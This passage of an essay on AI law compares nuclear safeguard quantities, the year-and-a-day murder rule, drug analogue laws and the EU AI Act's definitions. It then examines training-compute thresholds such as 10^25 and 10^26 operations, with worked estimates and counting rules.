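Katalina's model for a good precursor is nuclear arms control. Katalina argues that nuclear treaties ban concrete things, including 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, rather than "whatever weapons might end humanity". This is the most persuasive part of the post, but it misdescribes what those two numbers are used for.

The figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The agency calls each one a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for the usual losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, the 25 kilograms refers to the uranium-235 in the material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the figures set goals for inspection. Inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody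 could divert a significant quantity between visits.

According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a comprehensive agreement with a state covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so a state with 7 kilograms of plutonium isn't exempt. The state can request exemptions for such things as a few grams in a measuring instrument. A state with 9 kilograms hasn't necessarily broken any rule, because the agreement forbids diversion, which the glossary defines as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown".

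The prohibition itself is much like a murder statute. It names a purpose, making a nuclear explosive, and leaves out the design of the bomb. Because of the last three words of the definition, inspectors don't have to prove what a government intended to do with missing plutonium. Officials use the kilogram quantities at a lower level, to decide how often to send inspectors. An AI law could copy this arrangement by combining an abstract prohibition with a measurable quantity that officials use to decide where to look.

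Experts disagree about the quantities, even though the physics of a chain reaction is well understood. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, recall arguing that the IAEA's figures for bomb-ready material are technically indefensible. They said the figures should be about one-eighth as large, or about 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

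The IAEA itself may have said that its plutonium threshold was too high. An NRDC report cites an August 1994 *Wall Street Journal* headline to that effect. The threshold is still 8 kilograms. Moore explains that halving it would be impractical because the agency would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states already underfund it.

AI regulators would start from a worse position than nuclear inspectors. A physicist can calculate how much plutonium will sustain a chain reaction but, as one of Katalina's readers remarked, nobody knows the equivalent for AGI. Nor does anyone know whether a single number could express it. If nuclear inspectors have kept a doubtful threshold for more than thirty years because changing it is expensive, an AI threshold could easily stay in force after its justification no longer holds.

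### A year and a day

Murder law also had a numerical threshold for centuries. Under the year-and-a-day rule, a court could not convict anyone of murder unless the victim had died within a year and a day of the attack. The US Supreme Court set out the rule's history in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), which FindLaw reproduces. The rule probably dates from the thirteenth century, when doctors had no reliable way to show that an old wound had caused a death, so a short interval between attack and death served as a proxy for causation.

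In May 1994 Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in the heart with a butcher's knife. Bowdery's heart stopped during surgery. The surgeons revived him, but the lack of oxygen had destroyed his higher brain functions, and he lay in a coma until he died of a kidney infection in August 1995, about fifteen months after the stabbing. The old rule would have barred a murder conviction because of that delay, even though nobody disputed the medical examiner's testimony tracing the death to the knife wound.

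Judges had created the rule, which Tennessee's murder statute didn't mention, and the state's supreme court abolished it in 1999. The court cited advances in medicine, better trial procedure and changes in sentencing in its ruling, which is also on FindLaw. The US Supreme Court then upheld Rogers's conviction by five votes to four. The justices disagreed over whether a court could apply the change to a stabbing that had already happened. Rogers offered no reason for keeping the rule.

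The definition of murder did not need to change, because the threshold had only ever been a substitute for evidence that doctors could now supply. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a rough number in AI law until better tests exist, but the change came slowly. Most American courts and legislatures that considered the rule in recent decades abolished it, long after medicine had made it obsolete. AI developers can find a more efficient training method within months, and if a legislature has written the number into a statute, judges can't simply discard it as Tennessee's judges discarded the murder rule.

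California chose a softer version of the rule. Under section 194 of its Penal Code, a death more than three years and a day after the attack creates a rebuttable presumption: the court must conclude that the killing was not criminal unless the prosecution proves otherwise. A man who dies four years after a stabbing can still be a murder victim if prosecutors overcome the presumption.

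## Laws that name techniques

Some AI laws and bills apply only to systems built using particular techniques. The best-known example is the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021.

### The list in Annex I

The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), defined an AI system as software that could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans had set. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I:

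- machine learning of every kind, including deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers
- logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems, in which programmers write down specialists' rules and the computer draws conclusions from them
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods

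Critics thought this was far too wide, mostly because of the entry on statistics and search. A trend line in a spreadsheet is a statistical approach that makes predictions, so under a literal reading of the draft, a shop that used one to forecast sales was using AI. Most of the draft's duties applied only to risky uses, so few would have applied to the shop. But an employer who ranked applicants with an equally simple formula could have faced the same duties as one who used a large neural network.

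The definition was also supposed to last. A European Parliament summary called it a "single future-proof definition of AI", and Madiega (2023), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for the Parliament, called it technology-neutral, meaning that it would apply whatever method a developer used. That description seems at odds with the list of methods attached to the definition. The Commission planned to keep the list current through delegated acts, which don't go through the full legislative process. Slovakia questioned this power in a working paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). It cited Article 290 of the EU's treaty, which lets legislators delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and the definition of AI seems fairly essential to an AI law.

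Critics also complained that the list would date quickly, but they were only partly right. ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months after the draft, ran on deep learning, which was on the list. It caused the drafters a great deal of trouble because the draft sorted systems by purpose and ChatGPT had no particular purpose. A list of narrower methods would have become outdated much faster. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Weitzel (2025) gives the example of a law on abusive images that defines AI as generative adversarial networks, a common way to generate images in 2018. By 2024 most image generators used a different method, diffusion, so the law would not have covered them.

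### From a list to "infers"

In December 2022 the EU's member governments agreed to drop statistics from the definition, to separate AI from simpler software. The definition in the final Act of 2024 lists no techniques. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The system may keep learning after its release, but it doesn't have to.

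The definition now depends almost entirely on the word "infers". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the word covers both producing an answer from a question and the building phase, in which particular techniques allow a system to work out how to produce its answers. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, names those techniques as machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The more abstract wording therefore kept two of the three entries in Annex I, though in a less prominent place.

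Canada also saw a proposal to stop listing techniques. Its Bill C-27 of 2022, which never became law, covered systems that used "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique". Because the list ended with "or another technique", the named techniques did not limit what the bill covered. A proposed amendment, which Weitzel reprints in an appendix, replaced the list with a description of a system that makes inferences using a model.

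### What the guidelines exclude

The Commission first issued its guidelines on 6 February 2025 (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025) and adopted the final version that July. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They exclude four groups of software from the definition of an AI system.

| Excluded software | One of the Commission's examples | The Commission's reason |
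|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month | It follows fixed rules that people wrote |
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up part of a weather simulation | It makes an established method faster |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by preset rules | It doesn't learn from data |
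| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

The Commission's reasons for counting some systems as AI and excluding others are not very consistent. It excludes the chess program because people wrote its rules, but it counts an early expert system for medical diagnosis as AI even though people wrote those rules too. It also lists search among the techniques that make a system AI, although the chess program searches through moves.

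Logistic regression is a harder case. A welfare office might use it to estimate the chance that a claim is fraudulent. The method adds up weighted facts about the claimant to get a score, z, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). If z starts at −2 and rises by 0.5 for each late form and by 1 for a recent change of address, a claimant with two late forms and a new address has a z of 0, which gives a probability of 50%. A third late form raises z to 0.5 and the probability to about 62%. The computer finds the weights from past cases, often by gradient descent. A neural network with a single unit can do the same calculation.

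The guidelines list logistic regression among the established optimisation methods that don't go beyond basic data processing, and treat long use as a sign that a system belongs in that group. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calls this reasoning bizarre in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The criticism is reasonable, because researchers were building neural networks in the 1950s. The council also argues that the exclusion contradicts recital 12, under which learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to take a system beyond basic data processing. It reads the Act as covering logistic regression when it helps decide who gets public benefits, but not when it only speeds up another calculation.

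That is probably the most sensible reading, but it depends on what the software decides, which has little to do with technique. The boundary also matters less than the argument suggests, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, whatever the definition covers. It matters most for simple software in sensitive uses, such as the welfare office's formula.

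### A hundred definitions and a sundial

Weitzel's article is the broadest check on how legislators elsewhere have handled this problem. He collected one hundred laws, strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, using news reports, tracking services, law firms' alerts, think tanks and searches country by country. He then sorted the words of each definition by hand into common themes. Thirty-two of the texts don't define AI at all. The others combine several elements:

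| Element of the definition | Texts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| A machine or other stated physical basis | 48 |
| The word "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating output | 42 |
| Imitating human intelligence or ability | 36 |
| Pursuing objectives | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| Named techniques | 17 |

Only a quarter of the 68 texts that define AI mention a technique. Most legislators have chosen abstract wording, and Weitzel thinks most of them have done it badly. He finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a sundial. A sundial is "engineered" because somebody designed it using astronomy, and it "infers" in the loose sense that it converts the angle of the sun into a time. He argues similarly that the EU's definition covers Minecraft and Microsoft Word.

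The exact fraction may not be reliable. Weitzel writes in his abstract that a quarter of the definitions cover a sundial, but in his introduction he writes that the same quarter cover a dollar-store calculator, which is a different test. He refers readers to his section on method, where he counts the elements above but not the definitions that cover a sundial. He did the coding alone, and he says the collection isn't comprehensive. He meant to include only texts that a government or international body had enacted or adopted, but his appendix includes Canada's failed bill and a Kenyan draft. The general finding doesn't depend on the fraction, because readers can see from the definitions in the appendix how little some of them exclude.

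Weitzel's attack on the EU's wording is less convincing. Alan Turing showed that a simple machine, which reads and changes one symbol at a time on a tape, can carry out any computation. Weitzel concludes that all computation is just a large amount of "basic data processing", so no AI system can go beyond it. This is the fallacy of composition again. A court can ask instead whether people wrote the rules or a computer derived them from data. That test would exclude the sundial, though the expert systems show that it isn't perfect either.

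Weitzel's criticism of how the law describes objectives is stronger. The 2021 draft covered only systems with "human-defined objectives", wording that several countries took from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Weitzel points out that this definition would exclude an AI pursuing goals nobody gave it, the kind of system regulators would most want to cover. The final Act refers to "explicit or implicit" objectives. Weitzel thinks the gap remains, but the Commission's guidelines say implicit objectives can arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment, which should close most of the gap.

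Mistakes of this kind spread because drafters copy each other. According to a handbook from Aspen Digital, almost every legal definition of AI derives from one of four originals. Costa Rica's national strategy contains the EU's definition word for word.

### Named drugs, similar drugs and mind-altering drugs

Drug laws have used lists for decades, and people have a strong incentive to evade them. The American Controlled Substances Act of 1970 works mainly by naming molecules. Around 1980, underground chemists in California added a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) to fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. Alpha-methylfentanyl had much the same effect but wasn't on the list. The government listed it in 1981, and chemists moved on to other variants.

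Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Analogue Act, so that prosecutors no longer had to wait for an official to list each new molecule. The Act treats a substance as illegal if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest categories and the seller intends people to consume it. The substance must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

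The drawback was that nobody could be sure which substances the law covered. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called alphaethyltryptamine because chemists disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a banned drug, and even about how to measure similarity. Officials later banned it by name. Dealers also put "not for human consumption" on packets of stimulants that they sold as bath salts. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned such a dealer, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The justices thought this requirement reduced the problem of vagueness.

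Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 defines drugs by their effect instead of their chemical structure. It bans the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Chemists cannot get around the ban by altering a drug's molecule, because a drug without the effect would have no buyers. A 2018 Home Office review found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling such drugs, though street dealers had taken over part of the trade.

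But the definition also covers coffee, so Parliament had to exempt caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, medicines and food, and people soon disagreed about what the Act covered. The government's scientific advisers concluded in 2016 that "poppers", inhaled chemicals popular in nightclubs, were outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about laughing gas, that indirect effects count, which made the legal status of poppers uncertain again. Earlier trials over laughing gas had collapsed because defendants argued that it was an exempt medicine. In 2023 the government banned laughing gas by name under the older drugs law, which also let the police arrest people for possessing it.

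Both countries therefore kept their lists and used the vaguer rules to fill the gaps. Britain also made the consequences of its vaguer rule milder, since possessing a substance covered only by the 2016 Act is not an offence outside prisons. The United States has since tried an approach between naming substances and testing for similarity. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 bans a family of molecules, which it defines by the chemical changes that turn fentanyl into a member of the family. A chemist can check a molecule against that definition without guessing what a jury will find similar, but scientists objected that the family may include harmless substances and possible medicines.

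An AI law that covered neural networks "and anything substantially similar" would lead to the same disputes between experts as in *Forbes*, because computer scientists have no agreed measure of how similar two algorithms are. A law based only on effects would need an exemption like the one for coffee, and the Commission's exclusion of database searches and weekly averages already looks rather like one.

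The comparison with drug laws is less worrying for a law that names a broad family of techniques. Drug buyers don't care which molecule produces the effect, and companies that buy hiring software don't care which algorithm it uses. But a chemist can add a methyl group fairly easily, whereas nobody currently knows how to build a good chatbot without machine learning. A law that names machine learning would therefore be hard to evade by technical means, at least for now, while one that names a single type of neural network would be about as easy to evade as a list of molecules.

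### The case for being specific

The strongest argument for naming a technique is that the people who must obey the law can tell whether it applies to them. A programmer knows whether a system learned from data but may not know whether it "infers" or imitates human intelligence. Despite his doubts about definitions, Weitzel would prefer that legislators worried about powerful models refer to machine learning rather than inference. This would leave out expert systems, which he accepts because they have not shown comparable ability. He notes that even in chess, where fixed rules might seem ideal, AlphaZero beat the previous champion program by relying on machine learning.

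Naming a technique also keeps a law from covering ordinary software and lets legislators address a risk that only one kind of system creates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that the term "AI" causes confusion, much as "vehicle" would if people had no separate words for bicycles, buses and spacecraft. They distinguish predictive AI, which estimates things like whether a defendant will commit another crime, from generative AI, which produces text and images. Predictive systems often fail because the future is hard to predict, and a regulator could require their makers to compare predictions with what later happened. That requirement wouldn't work for generated pictures, which predict nothing, and a duty to label synthetic images wouldn't help someone given an unfair risk score.

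China regulates AI roughly by technique, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. The generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not institutions that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Weitzel's survey records no definition of AI in any of the three sets of rules, and they may not need one.

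But the categories overlap. A chatbot that ranks job applicants for an employer makes a prediction by generating text. If predictive and generative AI had separate laws, the employer could argue about which one applied. Schuett (2019), in *A Legal Definition of AI*, recommended that legislators avoid the term "artificial intelligence", because no definition of it meets the requirements of a legal one, and define particular designs, uses or capabilities instead. For the chatbot that ranks applicants, the use is the easiest of these to identify.

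### Should the law be neutral about technology?

Legal scholars were debating whether laws should be technology-neutral long before ChatGPT. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Bert-Jaap Koops showed that people use the term for several aims. They may want the law to treat online and offline conduct alike, to avoid favouring one technology over another, or to remain applicable as technology changes. Laws that last tend to be abstract, which leaves people less certain about what they require, so Koops thought legislators had to balance durability against certainty.

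Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, published a year later, distinguishes rules that are indifferent to technology, such as the definition of murder, from rules that single out one technology without favouring any version of it, such as a law that accepts every kind of electronic signature. The EU's definition of AI is meant to be the second kind, since it separates AI from other software but treats machine learning and expert systems alike. Excluding methods because they are old or simple makes it less neutral than it first appears.

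In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm defended laws that go out of date. A 1986 American law regulated devices that recorded the numbers dialled on a telephone line. In 2001 Congress rewrote it to cover routing and addressing information in general, which extended it to the internet and later technologies. Ohm worried that such wording gives the police new powers whenever technology changes, without a vote. A law about telephones forces the legislature to reconsider when people stop using them.

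This argument depends on the legislature returning to the subject, which Congress often fails to do. For decades it left in place a 1986 rule that gave weaker protection to emails more than 180 days old, long after people had begun to keep their messages for years. Ohm was also writing about limits on the government, where an outdated law may leave the police with too little power. An outdated AI safety law would leave developers with too few duties, and the public would bear the risk until Congress updated it.

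In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should write far fewer special rules of any kind. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to deepfakes, in which a new technology causes wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace durable legal principles with brittle ones. General law on fraud, negligence or discrimination already applies to people who use AI, and developers can't escape it by changing algorithms.

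Relying on general law seems largely right for familiar harms with identifiable victims. A fraudster who clones somebody's voice is still committing fraud. Elevators, another of Dickinson's examples, show the limits of this approach. American engineers have kept a detailed safety code for elevators since 1921, and few passengers would prefer to rely on the right to sue after a fall. General law, like the law against murder, mostly acts after the harm, so it is least useful against the dangers that people most want to prevent.

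### Laws that name a single product

The most specific way to describe a technology is to name a product. The US government did this in the order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was issued on 12 June 2026 and applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's Fox Business report, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), a commentary by Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, discusses the controls as "unprecedented".

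Because the order named Fable 5, nobody had to argue about whether the model was AI, and the order didn't accidentally cover ordinary software such as spreadsheets. The government could also impose and withdraw it within 18 days, much faster than a legislature could have acted. But the order didn't cover a rival's model with the same abilities, which could stay on the market. If Fable 5 had been retrained and renamed, it would have been unclear whether it was still the same product.

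Other developers also could not tell from the name how to avoid similar treatment. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official explained the controls by saying the company had damaged the government's trust by how it responded to concerns about vulnerabilities. If the official is right, the controls were imposed because of the model's weaknesses and the company's conduct, and other developers could learn this only from the news.

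A legislature can combine a name with a general test. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and also let the president designate other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary. TikTok knew at once that the law applied to it, and the owners of similar apps could read the conditions under which the president might designate theirs.

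## Thresholds counted in training operations

A law can also avoid naming a technique or a product by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The count includes multiplications and additions whichever algorithm they belong to, so the law would not need rewording if researchers replaced gradient descent with another method.

Laws that set thresholds in training operations are not completely neutral about technique. An expert system with hand-written rules uses no training operations, so it stays below any threshold, however capable it is. The EU's AI Act counts floating-point operations, while the 2023 American order and California's current law also count operations on whole numbers. A developer who trained a model entirely with whole numbers could therefore argue that, read literally, the EU's Act puts the model's total at zero. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute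 Thresholds*, prefer the general word "operations" because most training now uses floating-point numbers but might not always do so.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The usual estimate for a language model, with the weights called parameters and the word fragments called tokens, is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies the formula to two models. The larger one has the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

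| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | EU threshold (10^25) | California's threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

Training a model on more data can take it past a threshold even if its size stays the same. The smaller model would reach 10^25 operations at about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would reach 10^26 at about 41 trillion.

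The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend the formula only for some "dense" models, meaning those that use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token. Applying the formula to all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. The chips actually perform about 3.6 × 10^24, well under the EU's.

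The other method calculates the total from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by each chip's top speed, and by the average share of that speed the chips achieved. If the example chatbot's 30,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at half that speed, they perform 4.5 × 10^25 operations in three million seconds, or about 35 days. This agrees with the estimate from the chatbot's size.

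The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The guidelines also ask for the figure to two significant digits, which is more precision than a 30% margin supports. Heim and Koessler think the details of measurement aren't critical, because the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to find the biggest models, but the details still matter to a developer just below the threshold.

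### From an American stopgap to the current laws

President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first law to use such a threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The order required the Commerce Department to decide which models should be reported, and set a threshold of 10^26 operations until it had done so. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a specialised model could help somebody design a dangerous organism with far less training than a chatbot needs.

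President Trump later revoked the order, but California and New York use its temporary figure in their own laws. California's current law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), applies to foundation models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its amended form in March 2026, uses the same number (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Both states add a revenue test for their heavier duties. Neither adopted the order's lower threshold for biological data.

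The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations in the AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high-impact capabilities" and poses what it calls systemic risk. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the threshold, from 12 developers, by June 2025. The earliest was GPT-4, from March 2023. The European threshold was therefore close to the training totals of the strongest models on sale while legislators were negotiating the Act. The American threshold was above those of all models publicly known at the time, so its reporting requirement applied mostly to the next generation.

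Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written soon after the veto of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, defends the American approach. It suggests a threshold between GPT-4 and its expected successor. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and if the tests found none, the government could raise it and wait for the next generation.

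The Commission's guidelines later added a third threshold. A model is normally "general-purpose" if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or pictures or video from text. The Commission based this figure on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. It had first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that the smaller models in its sample, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

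The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and its *General FAQ* describes doing so as a duty when technology requires it. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, however, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and member governments had asked for one.

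### What developers have to count

Developers do a lot of computing that is only loosely connected with the finished model, so a threshold needs rules about what to include. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission generally counts everything that contributes to the model's abilities:

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and later training by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
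| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests | No |
| Training a stronger model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated. Producing it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model generates tokens without adjusting its weights. The example chatbot, with its 500 billion parameters, would need 10^24 operations to generate a trillion tokens. Even if the developer kept only the best tenth to train the next model, all 10^24 operations would count, because the model had to generate every sample before the developer could choose among them. If the developer used none of the data, none of the operations would count.

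For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only the operations that directly contribute to changing the model's weights. A developer may therefore have two different totals for the same model.

California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Heim and Koessler would leave out all later training. They say that the research linking operations to performance is about pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). They also say that measuring fine-tuning is impractical because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as using five to twenty times more operations in pre-training would.

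Their argument is weaker now, because developers use much more computing power for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. The practical difficulty remains when a different company does the later training, and the Commission has a separate rule for that. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the operations that went into the original. For the example chatbot, that threshold is 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same modification takes more operations on a larger model. SB 1047 had used a fixed number, 3 × 10^25.

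If the company doesn't know how many operations the original model took to train and can't estimate it, it must use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Training such a model usually takes more than 10^25 operations, so a company that knows the total gets a higher limit than one that doesn't.

The Commission admits that few modifications come near a third. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said businesses that make small modifications shouldn't be unduly burdened. But if Howard is right that changing less than 0.1% of a model's weights can transform its behaviour, somebody could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission's guidelines seem to make the original developer responsible for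 that risk, since the developer is supposed to foresee the effects of modest changes.

### The case for counting

Heim and Koessler argue that the number of operations used in training is currently the best basis for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. This number is a useful guide to ability because researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, in which more operations, with more data and parameters to match, fairly reliably mean fewer errors in a model's predictions.

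Ability improves less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on a simple arithmetic test, and scores rose sharply only at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which treats a nearly correct answer as wrong. Either way, a regulator who knows how many operations went into training a model can guess that it is powerful, but not which dangerous things it can do.

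Developers can also estimate the total before training starts, because they have to reserve chips and money well in advance. Nobody can test the model's abilities at that stage, because it doesn't exist yet. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations, which may be before training has finished.

Outsiders can roughly check a developer's count of training operations. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can multiply these by the chips' speed without seeing the customer's data or weights. The result is only an upper limit, because some of the computing may not count under the rules. A developer that rented 30,000 chips for 35 days might say that a third of the time went on failed experiments, which the EU doesn't count, and the cloud company would have difficulty proving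 otherwise.

Small developers benefit because operations cost money. The example chatbot needs 25 million chip-hours, which would cost $50 million at $2 per hour. At the same rate, the three thresholds work out as follows:

- 10^26 operations: about $110 million
- 10^25 operations: about $11 million
- 10^23 operations: about $110,000

The claim that thresholds spare small developers is therefore convincing for the two higher ones. A university department or a small company could afford to train a model above the lowest one, but the duties at that level mainly concern documentation and copyright, and the EU exempts some open-source models from some of them.

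When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Transformer replies that a government has to use cost and computation to decide which systems to examine if it is to assess actual risks affordably. Without some threshold, every start-up would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests, nearly all of them on models that obviously posed no such danger. Other criteria for choosing which models to test, such as the number of users, can be applied only after a model's release.

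None of these writers claims that the count measures risk. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter". They would use it to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine most of the safety measures. They would also let the count alone trigger some precautions, provided that developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. Transformer adds that a count does not help with problems such as racial bias or sexual images made without consent, which small models can also cause.

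Testing can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

### Weather, chess and video games

Plenty of harmless computing uses enormous numbers of operations. The fastest scientific supercomputers perform more than 10^18 operations per second, and scientists use them to simulate the climate, exploding stars and the ageing of nuclear warheads. A machine running at exactly 10^18 operations per second would pass the EU's threshold after 116 days and California's after a little over three years. A million people playing video games continuously on consoles that each perform 10^13 operations per second would together pass the EU's threshold in under 12 days. A law that counted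 only operations would need a rule for whether to treat their play as one computation or a million.

Counting only training operations solves most of this problem. A traditional weather simulation uses equations that physicists wrote to calculate how air and water will move. It doesn't train a model, so its training total is zero even if it runs for years. A game console drawing a forest doesn't train a model either.

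But scientists now also train AI models to forecast the weather, and engineers have trained programs to play chess and video games. The laws exclude most of these with a second condition. California's law applies only to foundation models, a term that usually means models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The EU's applies only to general-purpose models, and the European Commission gives examples of models this excludes. Each model below used 10^24 training operations, ten times the normal threshold for a general-purpose model.

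| What the developer trained the model to do | Can it generate language, or pictures or video from text? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Model the weather or a physical system | No | No |
| Turn speech into text | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Generate songs from written lyrics | Yes | No, if it can do little else |

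The speech and music models meet both of the Commission's simple tests, the amount of training computation and the kind of output, but they don't count as general-purpose because they can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. Conversely, an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations would still count as general-purpose.

In one example, the Commission says that a model that only sharpens images passes the test for output because it generates images, even though the test requires it to generate them from text. The result is the same either way, because sharpening images is a narrow task.

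So the count alone doesn't exclude harmless computation. The exclusion also depends on a description of ability, "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is much vaguer than 10^23. The vagueness matters little for a chess program, which is clearly not a general-purpose model. A model that only writes computer code and runs experiments on the results would be harder to classify.

The qualifier also excludes some models that may be harmful. A model trained only on the genomes of viruses can't hold a conversation and can do only a narrow range of tasks, so it would probably fall outside both the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's law, however many operations its training took. The Commission's power to designate models wouldn't help, because it also covers only general-purpose models. Biden's order set a separate threshold for biological models, but the current laws have no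 equivalent.

### Checking the chips without watching everyone

The thresholds now in force rely mainly on developers to report their own totals. A government that distrusted those reports, or two governments that distrusted each other, would want to check the hardware. Such checks raise Togelius's fear again that officials would end up monitoring ordinary people's laptops.

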